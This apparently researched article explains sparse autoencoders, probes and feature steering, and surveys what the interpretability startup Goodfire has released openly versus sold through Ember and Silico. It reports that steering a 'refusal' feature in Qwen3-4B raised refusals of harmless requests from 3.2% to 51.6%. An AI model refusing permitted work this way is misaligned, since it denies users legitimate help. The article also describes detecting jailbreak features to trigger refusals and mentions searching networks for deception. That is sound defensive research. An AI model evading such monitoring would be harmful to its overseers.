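# Venture-funded interpretability startups: what they release openly and what they sell

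## What do interpretability startups make, and which parts can be released?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Universities and the large AI laboratories did most of the early work, and in the last few years a handful of companies have tried to make a business of it. Goodfire, for example, is a San Francisco startup that announced its first funding in August 2024 and builds tools for looking inside AI models and changing how they behave. Such a firm can give away files that anyone could copy and charge for services that are available only while it keeps machines running.

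### Activations, features and probes

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, each of the 80 layers produces a list of 8,192 numbers. If a user types "Oh great, another Monday" and the model responds in kind, those lists contain information that "great" is sarcastic.

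On the usual view, no single entry in a token's activations represents sarcasm. In a toy example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Using combinations lets a network store far more concepts than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern of this kind that appears to stand for one concept. Geometrically, it is a direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a token counts as sarcastic to the degree that its activations point in the direction for sarcasm.

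Someone who already knows what to look for can build a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one property. To detect sarcasm, for example, a developer runs the model on sarcastic and sincere sentences, records the activations, and fits a linear boundary between the two groups. For Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting probe has 8,192 weights and a threshold, and takes almost no storage or compute. But a probe built from sarcastic product reviews may miss dry understatement, because its accuracy depends on its examples. A probe also can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

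### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Write x for the activations of one token (d numbers) and m for the number of features, with m much larger than d. In slightly simplified notation, the version that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out has an encoding step and a decoding step:

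f = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

Each of the m rows of the matrix E acts as a detector for one feature. The function σ sets negative results to zero, so f is a list of m feature strengths, most of them zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, and the decoder adds up the active directions to get x̂, an approximate copy of x. The offsets b and c are short lists of constants. Training adjusts all four to make this quantity small:

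loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant λ, and it penalises the SAE for using many features at once. A higher λ makes the SAE use fewer features but copy the activations less accurately. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this loss to small language models. The loss doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that the best way to describe activations with few features is to use features that match recurring things in text, such as sarcasm.

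L0 is the number of features active at once (the non-zero entries in f), usually averaged over many tokens. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives an L0 of 121 for the larger model's SAE. If that SAE has about 65,000 features, fewer than one in 500 is active on a typical token. In *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's first open set of SAEs, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) replaced the sum of strengths in the loss with L0 itself and gave each feature its own threshold, below which its strength becomes zero. Using L0 penalises the number of active features regardless of their strength, but L0 changes in jumps, so training has to approximate its slope.

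Once training has covered enough text, a hypothetical feature 20,417 might switch on at "great" in the Monday sentence and at "well done, genius", but stay off for "great, thanks". The m learned features together make up the feature dictionary for that layer of that model.

### Labels and steering

At this point the sarcasm feature is only a number. It still needs a feature label, which is written by looking at the texts that activate it. With tens of thousands of features, another AI model usually does this. The results can be uneven, as entries on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, show. For feature 65279 of Goodfire's Llama SAE, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced the label "running large models". Neuronpedia lists "model" and "models" among the words that feature makes more likely, so the label is at least plausible. The label for feature 45033 is "Burberry, Gebiss,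 ebikes, arbres", which is unhelpful, and a saved copy of the entry for feature 44875 has no label at all. Three entries are too few to show how often labels are wrong, but they do illustrate that a label is a guess about a feature and a separate object from it.

Steering made SAEs look like a product. To make a model more sarcastic, an engineer adds the sarcasm feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing x with x + αw, where w is the feature's column of D and α sets the strength. If asked about the weather, the model might then reply sarcastically that rain is just what everyone was hoping for.

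In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) at Goodfire steered the model with a feature for pirate speech as it answered a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. The answer had a few pirate touches at strength 0.4 and was fully in pirate style at around 0.5. Most facts were still right at 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were wrong at 1.4, although the AI model that graded the answers kept giving high marks. He and colleagues found a "refusal" feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Steering with it raised refusals of harmful requests on one standard test set from 68.5% to 95%, and refusals of harmless requests from 3.2% to 51.6%. They stress the increase for harmful requests, but a company that wanted to ship the model would care at least as much about the increase for harmless ones.

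A classifier can also use feature strengths as inputs. In the post introducing Ember, its hosted service, Goodfire reported 75% accuracy at judging the sentiment of financial text from three features, including "business expansion". McGrath and colleagues add that narrow, very sparse SAEs steer better, while broad ones probably classify better. A firm may therefore want several SAEs for one model.

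Researchers disagree about how much all this is worth. According to Astral Codex Ten, enthusiasm for SAEs faded in 2024 and 2025 because different teams found different features in the same model, a feature that supposedly meant "God" also fired on unrelated text, and SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, has since argued that SAEs may be less necessary than people thought, because most single neurons are readable after all. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the old model GPT-2 XL in 2023 and now puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%, based on a random sample of 500. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that anyone can ever guarantee such readings are complete. TheZvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against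 comparing the 1.7% with the roughly 90% that Cammarata estimates for a newer model, since the two figures measure different things. If Cammarata is right, firms would have less need for a learned dictionary, and more of the value would be in the labels and the software that writes them.

### The parts

A firm that has done the work above holds at least eight things, and it can decide about each of them separately.

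| Part | What the recipient gets | What supplying it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The method and selected results | Writing it once |
| Training code | The means to train another SAE | A tidy copy, then upkeep |
| SAE weights | The feature dictionary (E, D, b and c) | A file of a few gigabytes |
| Feature labels | Names for the dictionary's entries | A text file of a few megabytes |
| Activation data | The recorded numbers that trained the SAE | Terabytes of storage and transfer |
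| Hosted API | Feature readings and steering without hardware of one's own | GPUs for as long as the service lasts |
| Research platform | Software for running whole investigations | Engineers, support, security |
| Findings about a customer's model | An account of what that model has learned or gets wrong | The customer's consent |

Both startups and larger companies release some of these parts without the others. He and colleagues, who work mostly at Alibaba, promised in their paper to release code and weights "in the coming months". *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is an open set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, but He and colleagues point out that its training relied on Qwen's proprietary data, so outsiders can use the SAEs but cannot reproduce them. Google DeepMind releases nearly all of the parts for its Gemma 3 models. Its download page links to weights, a technical report, tutorials and a demonstration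 built by Neuronpedia. Goodfire published the weights of its Llama 3.3 70B SAE without a file of labels, and on the model card it referred readers who wanted labels to Ember. An outside group produced the SAE's labels on Neuronpedia by running its own labelling model.

Findings about a customer's model differ from a startup's other products because the startup does not own the model. When Goodfire raised money in April 2025, Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, praised its tools for extracting new biological concepts from Evo 2, the institute's DNA model. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quoted him as part of the funding news, so his praise is an endorsement, not an independent check. Arc may be happy to share findings about Evo 2, but a bank might not want to share findings about its fraud model.

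### Why a dictionary is cheap to hand over

The right-hand column of the table hides very large differences, and a little arithmetic brings them out. E has m × d entries and D has d × m, so an SAE has about 2dm weights (the offsets add a trivial amount). For Llama 3.3 70B, d is 8,192. With m = 65,536:

2 × 8,192 × 65,536 ≈ 1.07 billion weights

At two bytes each, the 1.07 billion weights take up 2.1 GB. The width of 65,536 is a safe inference because the weights file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is 4.3 GB at four bytes per weight, which gives the same 1.07 billion, and Neuronpedia's feature numbers run to at least 65279. At 50 characters each, 65,536 labels would take up about 3 MB.

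Using Goodfire's SAE also requires running Llama 3.3 70B, because the SAE takes the model's activations as input. The model's 70 billion weights take up about 140 GB at two bytes each. Goodfire pays once to put the 4.3 GB SAE file on a download site, but a hosted service has to keep the whole model loaded on expensive processors and pay for every request. Neuronpedia began hosting Llama and the SAE in late 2025, with batch requests limited to four prompts of at most 256 tokens, according to its *Fall Update*. An SAE for a closed model is of little use to outsiders even if its maker publishes it, because they can't get the model's activations.

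Activation data are larger than either. One token at one layer of Llama takes 16 KB, so a billion tokens take about 16 TB. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, over 3 billion tokens, which took 33 TB after compression. Recording every layer would take many times more. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly a thousand terabytes) and used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the follow-up to Gemma Scope, reports about 110 petabytes.

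A dictionary that is easy to release can still take a lot of work to make, though it is easy to overestimate the resources needed. Goodfire's figures for Kimi K2 (14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs) put recording the model's activations at roughly 480 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a well-funded university group. That excludes training the SAE and the engineers' time, and engineers are probably scarcer than GPUs.

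### Open weights and open source

Firms often call a downloadable SAE "open source", but "open weights" is usually more accurate. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone may download, with or without the code and data that produced them. The best-known definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, is stricter. It requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose. For AI systems, it also requires the training code and enough detail about the data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

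Goodfire calls its Llama SAE an open-source tool on the model card, but releases it under Meta's Llama 3.3 licence, which forbids certain uses and requires the largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Goodfire trained the SAE on a public set of chat logs, so its training data are more open than those of *Qwen-Scope*. An SAE can also have a different licence from the model it describes. Lieberum and colleagues released their SAEs under a permissive Creative Commons licence, while the Gemma 2 models are under Google's own terms.

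### Venture money and the public benefit corporation

A venture fund invests money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families, typically for about ten years, by buying minority stakes in young companies. It earns its return when another company buys the startup or the startup goes public. Most stakes return little, so a fund depends on a few that grow enormously. Startups raise the money in rounds, each of which sets a valuation for the company. Goodfire raised $7 million in a seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, according to a Goodfire press release. A $50 million round led by Menlo Ventures followed in April 2025, and in February 2026 Goodfire announced $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors in the last round bought 12% of the company.

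Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The rules vary by state, but in Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies register, directors must balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. They must also report to shareholders on the purpose at least every two years. They need not rank the purpose above profit, show the report to the public, hire an outside auditor or release any research. Goodfire's press release gives its purpose as "advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems", which a board could pursue by publishing a feature dictionary or by selling access to one. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, so a researcher who loses access to a tool cannot. In a private company, the shareholders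 who sue need at least 2% of the shares.

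## What has Goodfire released for anyone to use?

Goodfire has both published and sold a good deal of its work. By mid-2026 it had six repositories of SAE weights and two datasets on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. It had also made several code packages public and published more than thirty papers and posts. Most of the releases include only some of the eight parts listed earlier, so users often have to rebuild missing parts before they can use the rest.

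### The SAEs behind Ember

Goodfire's first published SAE work was on an older model, Llama-3-8B. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from September 2024, describes how the team tried many settings and mixtures of text. The team got the best features for chat from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations with chatbots. Goodfire published that finding but apparently not the SAE, which isn't on its Hugging Face page.

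When Goodfire launched Ember, its hosted API, in December 2024, it promised to release the SAEs behind it "in the upcoming weeks". On 10 January 2025, it released one SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B (L0 of 91) and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B (L0 of 121), both trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The release gave competitors access to a central part of Goodfire's product.

Goodfire's folder for the larger model contains the weights, a 480-byte configuration file and a short description, but no training code. Someone training a similar SAE would know which dataset and layer to use and what L0 to aim for. They could also start from the design Anthropic published in April 2024, which Goodfire says it used as its own starting point. They would have to find the other settings by trial and error. Goodfire also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score steered replies from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as melancholy,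 but it published no scores with the announcement, so there are none to compare a replacement SAE against.

Goodfire removed what it calls "toxic features" from both SAEs before publishing them, but doesn't say how many. It invites safety researchers to request the missing features by email. The 8B SAE is under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, which has much the same restrictions as the 3.3 licence on the larger SAE.

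Goodfire offered feature labels only through Ember, which it has since deprecated, so a new user has to recreate them or use Neuronpedia's. To write its labels, Neuronpedia first ran 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each (1.28 million tokens in total), taken from the same chat logs, and recorded which features were active. With 121 features active on each token, the average feature fires about 2,400 times, which is plenty for writing a label. But some features are much rarer and may fire so seldom that there is almost nothing to base a label on.

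### DeepSeek R1

In April 2025 Goodfire released two SAEs for layer 37 of DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire describes them as the first public SAEs for a true reasoning model, and for any model of that size. It trained one on its own set of reasoning problems, which it also released, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large public set of math problems. Goodfire's own set appears to be r1-collect on Hugging Face, which has about 27,300 entries.

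The configuration file for the maths SAE in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* has three settings: an input size of 7,168, an expansion factor of 4, and k = 128. The dictionary therefore has 7,168 × 4 = 28,672 features, fewer than half as many as the one for Llama 3.3 70B, although R1 is almost ten times as large. Instead of using the penalty λ, the SAE keeps the k = 128 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Its roughly 411 million weights would take up 1.6 GB at four bytes each, so an ordinary laptop could load it.

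R1 takes up roughly 700 GB, which is too much for most independent researchers. To help them, Goodfire also uploaded databases of the passages on which each feature was strongest, according to its model card, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Researchers can use these databases to study the features without running R1.

Goodfire has named a few features, such as "Answer Quickly", and made an interactive map of the reasoning SAE, but it doesn't mention a file of feature labels. Labels would be easy to produce from the databases. At 1,000 tokens of examples per feature, labeling all 28,672 features would take about 29 million tokens of input. A small commercial model can process that for well under $100, though checking the quality of the labels would cost more.

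The R1 SAEs are under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, and is far looser than Meta's terms. Goodfire did not release the software it used to run R1 and train the SAEs, so another group could start from the same problems but would need its own way to record activations from a model of that size. Goodfire first uploaded the wrong file for one of the SAEs and replaced it on 17 April, two days after the announcement.

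The accompanying post includes useful guidance on steering R1. With ordinary models, Goodfire usually starts steering at the first token of the reply. This failed with R1, whose English reasoning begins with "Okay," more than 95% of the time. Steering worked only when it started after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire's explanation is that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt because such phrases appeared so often in its training.

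Goodfire also found that steering some features too strongly made R1 return to its original behaviour, and that steering them even more strongly made its text incoherent. It suspects that R1 detects its own confusion and corrects for it, but says it hasn't investigated the effect systematically. If the effect is common, someone who strengthens an honesty feature could get the original behaviour back without noticing.

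### SAEs for images, DNA and gpt-oss

The next SAE on the Hugging Face page, dated 27 May 2025, is for SDXL Turbo, an image generator. Goodfire published a post the same day about painting with a diffusion model's features. The newest SAE, dated 8 August 2025, is for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI had released three days earlier. The SAE's name includes "Hackathon", so it may have been made quickly. The listing has no licence for either SAE, and it is unclear whether labels or training code came with them.

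More is known about the SAE for Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model. Goodfire trained SAEs on layer 26 in collaboration with Arc, according to its *Interpreting Evo 2*. They are BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit k across a whole batch. For n positions in the DNA, the SAE keeps the n × k strongest feature readings, so one stretch can use more features than another. Goodfire's repository *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* contains the SAE from the Evo 2 paper that covers both prokaryotes (bacteria and similar organisms) and eukaryotes (such as plants and animals). The findings appeared in February 2025, and the repository existed by June.

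Biologists have already marked genes and other known elements in many genomes, so a team can label features by comparing them with those marks instead of using a language model's guesses, which would be poor labels for DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows features that correspond to known genomic concepts in 100 bacterial genomes. It ranks them by F1 score, which falls when a feature fires in the wrong places or misses the right ones. These labels are more reliable than the ones for Llama, but they cover only what biologists have already described. A biologist hoping for a discovery would care most about the features that match nothing known.

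The model card for the Evo 2 SAE lists no licence. Goodfire evidently meant people to use the file, but under ordinary copyright rules, others don't have clear permission to adapt or sell it.

### Research code

In June 2025 Goodfire released code for a different method, parameter decomposition, which analyses a model's weights. An SAE might show that a model has a "Paris feature", to use Goodfire's example, without showing how the model constructs it. Parameter decomposition is meant to show how. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduces a version, SPD, that splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. For every input, a small trained function estimates how much each piece matters. Training turns down the pieces estimated to be unimportant by random amounts, and penalises both changes in the network's output and the number of pieces that matter. If it works, a few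 pieces account for what the network does with any given input.

Goodfire published a library for running the method and repeating the paper's experiments, along with a public log of the runs, *SPD paper report*. By early 2026 the code repository, *SPD*, also contained an application for browsing the pieces and tools for labelling them with an outside language model. The code works with many language models from Hugging Face, as long as their layers are of a few common types. Users have to supply their own GPUs (some example commands specify 24) and pay for the labelling model. Goodfire calls the repository an open source research project and invites outsiders to contribute, but its exact licence is unclear.

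SPD is the most complete of these releases, and most of its experiments use toy networks or very small language models. Goodfire has not released the software it used to run R1. It may be protecting its most valuable code, or its large-scale software may be tied to its own machines and need months of cleanup before outsiders could use it.

In October 2025 Goodfire released *Scribe*, a package that gives commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex access to notebooks. An agent that runs ordinary scripts has to reload a large model for each experiment, but in a notebook the model stays in memory between experiments. Goodfire's researchers had used the tool with AI agents themselves. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the public package as a basic implementation, so the in-house version may do more. Goodfire also published a set of interpretability tasks on which to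 try the agents. The licence is unclear here too, and the user pays for the agent.

### Releases in 2026

Goodfire added no SAEs to its Hugging Face page between August 2025 and mid-2026, but it published research faster than before. Its own research list has 18 items from January to mid-June 2026, one of them a summary of another, compared with 16 for all of 2025. Only one of the 18 titles mentions SAEs. Goodfire may have had few new SAEs to release because its researchers had moved on to other methods.

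One of those methods extended SPD. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published on 5 May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decompose a language model's weights and trace how the pieces interact to produce a particular output. In their forum post on the paper, they describe this as a new kind of circuit analysis and say that more work remains. It is unclear whether they released the decomposed weights. Some of the code may be in the SPD repository, which already contained work later than the 2025 paper.

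It is also unclear whether Goodfire released code with *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* (November 2025) or with its May 2026 papers on neural geometry, which study the shapes that related concepts form in a model's activations. Research groups often host such code elsewhere, so its absence from Hugging Face is only weak evidence that it wasn't released.

Another partial release from Goodfire's biology work involves EVEE, its tool for predicting the effects of genetic variants. According to Backlist's *Goodfire open-sources EVEE MCP for genetic variant effect prediction* (2026), which reposts the company's May 2026 announcement, Goodfire open-sourced a connector that lets AI assistants use EVEE, with instructions for Claude. The announcement doesn't cover the predictor itself. The free connector may still depend on a service that Goodfire runs, in which case it would stop working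 if the service closed.

Goodfire also uploaded a dataset of activations in mid-2026, apparently from a robot-control model. Researchers can use recorded activations to train an SAE or a probe without running the original model.

### What came with each release

In the table, "not found" means the part is missing from both the announcement and the download page. It may exist elsewhere. Neither "not found" nor "unclear" is evidence that Goodfire withheld anything.

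| Release | Weights | Code | Labels | Data | Licence | Left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B SAEs, January 2025 | Yes, minus "toxic features" | Example notebook; training code not found | Only through Ember | Public chat logs | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Labels, training code, activations |
| DeepSeek R1 SAEs, April 2025 | Yes | Loading code; training code not found | Strongest examples for each feature; labels not found | Both problem sets | MIT | Labels, software to run R1 and train on it |
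| SDXL Turbo SAE, May 2025; gpt-oss-20b SAE, August 2025 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably labels |
| SPD, June 2025 | Public log of runs | Yes, including training | Software to write them | Enough to repeat the experiments | "Open source"; terms unclear | Processors, labelling costs |
| Evo 2 SAE, by June 2025 | Yes | Not found | Known genomic concepts, in Arc's viewer | Unclear | None on the card | Training code, meaning of unmatched features |
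| Scribe and task set, October 2025 | Not applicable | Yes, a basic version | Not applicable | Test tasks | Unclear | An AI agent and a model to study |
| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EVEE connector, May 2026 | Unclear | Connector only | Not applicable | Unclear | "Open source"; terms unclear | Possibly the predictor |
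| Robot-model activations, mid-2026 | Not applicable | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | An SAE or probe |

### Cammarata's essay on single neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay behind the neuron counts mentioned earlier. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation, which Cammarata helped to propose, is superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they rarely occur together. In passages quoted by TheZvi, he now argues that most of the apparent mess comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one concept and picks up related ones during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

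Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that fires for cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks arbitrarily pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata says it detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. In a language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and the Bengali also translated into "pr" words.

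The 70% figure for GPT-2 XL comes from an audit of 500 randomly chosen neurons out of 307,200, so the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. In a second audit, of the much newer Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activation as separate poles, because each may have its own meaning. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and calls the language-model audits preliminary.

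The definition of "one main job" matters much more than the sample size. Cammarata proposes that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with grouped meanings, since the network apparently treats them as similar. Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

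A made-up example in Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, helps show why this is hard to settle. A neuron fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which look unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces all of them. Ball uses the example to explain Cammarata's idea, but it also suggests an objection, because a clever person or a language model can find a common thread in almost any list. A fair test is to use the label to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron, then try them. The V-shape neuron seems to do well on such a test, but without the audit data, outsiders can't tell how many of the 90% would.

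Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata answers that understanding some parts of a network makes the rest easier to understand, as each solved clue in a crossword narrows down the others. He expects that mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for a fuzzy concept such as deception. This is still more of a hope than a result, and he calls the strongest version highly speculative.

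People outside interpretability research praised the essay most. TheZvi quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, was similarly enthusiastic on social media, but warned in his newsletter that Cammarata could be wrong about the finding or its meaning. Another observer said that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were only calling the essay fine. TheZvi considers it solid work that some readers overhyped. The specialists' cooler judgement deserves more weight, because they know best how many earlier explanations of neurons looked convincing until someone tested them.

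Goodfire had not yet published a planned technical companion paper when IBTimes UK reported on the essay. Neither that article nor the one in Hindustan Times mentions released code, neuron labels or the list of 500 neurons, though Goodfire may have published some of these. Anyone can download GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, so another group could run its own audit without training an SAE. If the audit materials aren't public, that group would have to write its own labelling software and decide for itself when two meanings count as one.

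## What has Goodfire sold, and who could get it?

Goodfire gave away SAEs while charging for the software and staff needed to use them. Its first paid product, Ember, cost less than $2 per million tokens, and developers could sign up for it on a website. The later products cost far more and are mostly meant for companies that train AI models.

### How Ember worked

Goodfire opened Ember to developers on 23 December 2024, after a closed trial. More than 200 researchers in 15 countries had used Goodfire's API at a hackathon the month before, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. The public version ran Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. In its launch post, Goodfire named three early users: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar risks; and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models misbehave.

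Developers used Ember by writing a short Python program that created a "variant" of one of the two models. The variant was a list of features to turn up or down. Ember applied the list each time the model ran, so the model's weights stayed the same. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to choose the features.

Auto Steer took the least effort. A developer who wanted a funnier chatbot typed a short description such as "be funny". Ember found features that seemed relevant, picked a strength for each, and returned a list of edits. The developer added the edits to the variant, then sent it ordinary chat messages.

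With feature search, the developer chose the features and set their strengths by hand. Typing "pirate" brought up features whose labels were close to that word in meaning. The search only worked if the labels were good. A pirate feature with a label about shipping might never have come up.

In contrastive search, the developer gave Ember two sets of example chats, paired in order. For instance, one set might contain formal answers to ten questions, and the other casual answers to the same ten. Ember looked for features that were active in one set but not in the other. Some of those would be irrelevant (casual answers may also be shorter, for example), so the developer also described the behaviour in words, and Ember re-ranked the features by how well they fitted the description.

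Conditional steering applied an edit only when another feature was active. In Goodfire's example, the developer configures Ember to set two joke features to 0.5 whenever the model talks like a pirate, and to stop the reply if the pirate features go above 0.75. Developers who didn't know which features to use as the trigger could describe the condition in words, and Ember would select the features.

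The same mechanism could also defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Ember could detect features typical of jailbreaks and turn up the model's refusal feature only when they appeared. Steering towards refusal all the time has serious drawbacks, as the Qwen3-4B experiment showed. Goodfire reported that its conditional version made the model much harder to jailbreak "without affecting performance, latency or cost". The effect on performance depends on how often the jailbreak features fire on innocent prompts.

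Contrary Research describes another use, in which a program interrupts the model when a feature for the Coca-Cola brand passes a threshold. The program looks up information about a brand partnership, adds it to the prompt and lets the model continue. A company would then pay for the lookup only when it was relevant to the conversation.

Developers could also read features without changing anything. One of Goodfire's examples finds sarcastic tweets by adding up the strengths of several sarcasm features, including "Dark humor or sarcasm about unpleasant situations", and keeping the tweets that score above 1.0. Developers could export the strengths and train their own classifiers on them.

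Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and decided case by case which safety researchers could have access to them. It also filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Some features were also unavailable in the SAEs published later.

Steering, Ember's basic operation, was also less reliable than the simple interface suggested. Users of the demo kept finding a narrow "sweet spot", below which steering did nothing and above which the model produced gibberish. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, later offered an explanation in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Models seem to arrange some concepts along curves, with the days of the week forming a circle. Ember pushed activations in a straight line, which from Monday to Friday cuts through the middle of the circle, where there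 is no day. Balsam says following the curve works better, but he also calls steering "cheating" as a solution, because it proves that a mechanism matters without repairing the model.

### What Ember cost

During the closed trial, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* listed prices of $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B model, counting both input and output. Users who only read the features of a message paid for the input alone. Goodfire said it expected to change these prices before the public launch.

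Goodfire apparently doubled its prices. In August 2025 Contrary Research put them at $0.35 and $1.90. It also reported that each customer organisation was limited to 50,000 tokens a minute across all its API use. Auto Steer and the automatic conditions were limited to 30 requests a minute, compared with 1,000 for simple searches, probably because they took more computing.

Contrary Research's profile of Goodfire is the only source for the higher prices and the cap. Its description of Ember's functions closely matches Goodfire's own guide, so it evidently draws on the documentation. But it also says that Goodfire formed its first partnerships "prior to 2024", which can't be right for a company founded in June 2024. The prices are probably correct for mid-2025.

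Even at the higher rate, small projects cost little. A student who ran 2,000 prompts through the 70B model, at 500 tokens each including the replies, would have paid $1.90.

### The end of the public API

Goodfire began selling Ember differently well before it closed the API. When it raised money in April 2025, it said it would develop the platform "in partnership with customers", according to SVDaily. By December 2025, Goodfire's *Customer Stories* described Ember as a platform companies already used in production, and invited interested readers to get in touch.

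In February 2026 Goodfire posted a notice that it had deprecated the Ember demo and the API, and that "Ember" now meant a platform for "select partners". The notice survives in a cached copy, so its exact date and wording are less certain than those of Goodfire's other announcements. Two other sources are consistent with it. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an entry in a directory of APIs, describes the company as consolidating its interpretability work into Silico, its newer platform, and the Cognitive Revolution's show notes refer to the "old Ember demo".

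Software companies usually deprecate a service some time before they switch it off. It is unclear when Ember stopped answering requests, how much warning customers got, or how Goodfire chose the partners who kept access. Goodfire announced its $150 million funding round the same month, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, but the timing could be a coincidence.

Goodfire could still steer large models. On the podcast Latent Space, its staff steered Kimi K2 live, a model about 14 times the size of the largest one on Ember. They turned a feature for Gen Z slang up and down across several layers, and the model could still use its tools. Developers who had paid for Ember by the token had no equivalent way to buy this capability.

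### Silico

Goodfire opened early access to Silico on 30 April 2026. While Ember let a developer's program adjust features in one of two Llama models, Silico gives a team an AI agent that plans and runs whole experiments on the team's own model. Goodfire calls this agent a "model neuroscientist". Silico also includes a workspace and the computing infrastructure to run the experiments.

If a company's robot keeps dropping cups, an engineer might ask Silico why. The agent could record the control model's activations during good and bad attempts, look for features that differ, change one to see if the robot still drops the cup, and report the evidence. The engineer could then change the training data. Ember would not have worked with the robot's model, and even with a model it supported, the engineer would have had to write each step.

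At first, people had to apply for access to Silico. Goodfire asked for their company, job title and goals on a form, *Request early access to Silico*, that was still in use in June 2026. At this stage, Goodfire listed no price on the product page and said it worked with companies training foundation models, the large general models that others adapt.

The wider launch came in the summer, at $1,000 per seat per month for enterprise customers, according to The Cognitive Revolution. The fee buys a pool of credits, which Balsam says is enough for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. He hopes to raise that to ten to twenty within a couple of months. At the current rate, a customer who uses the whole pool pays roughly $23 to $46 per experiment. Customers can exchange credits for GPU time or connect their own GPUs and avoid that charge.

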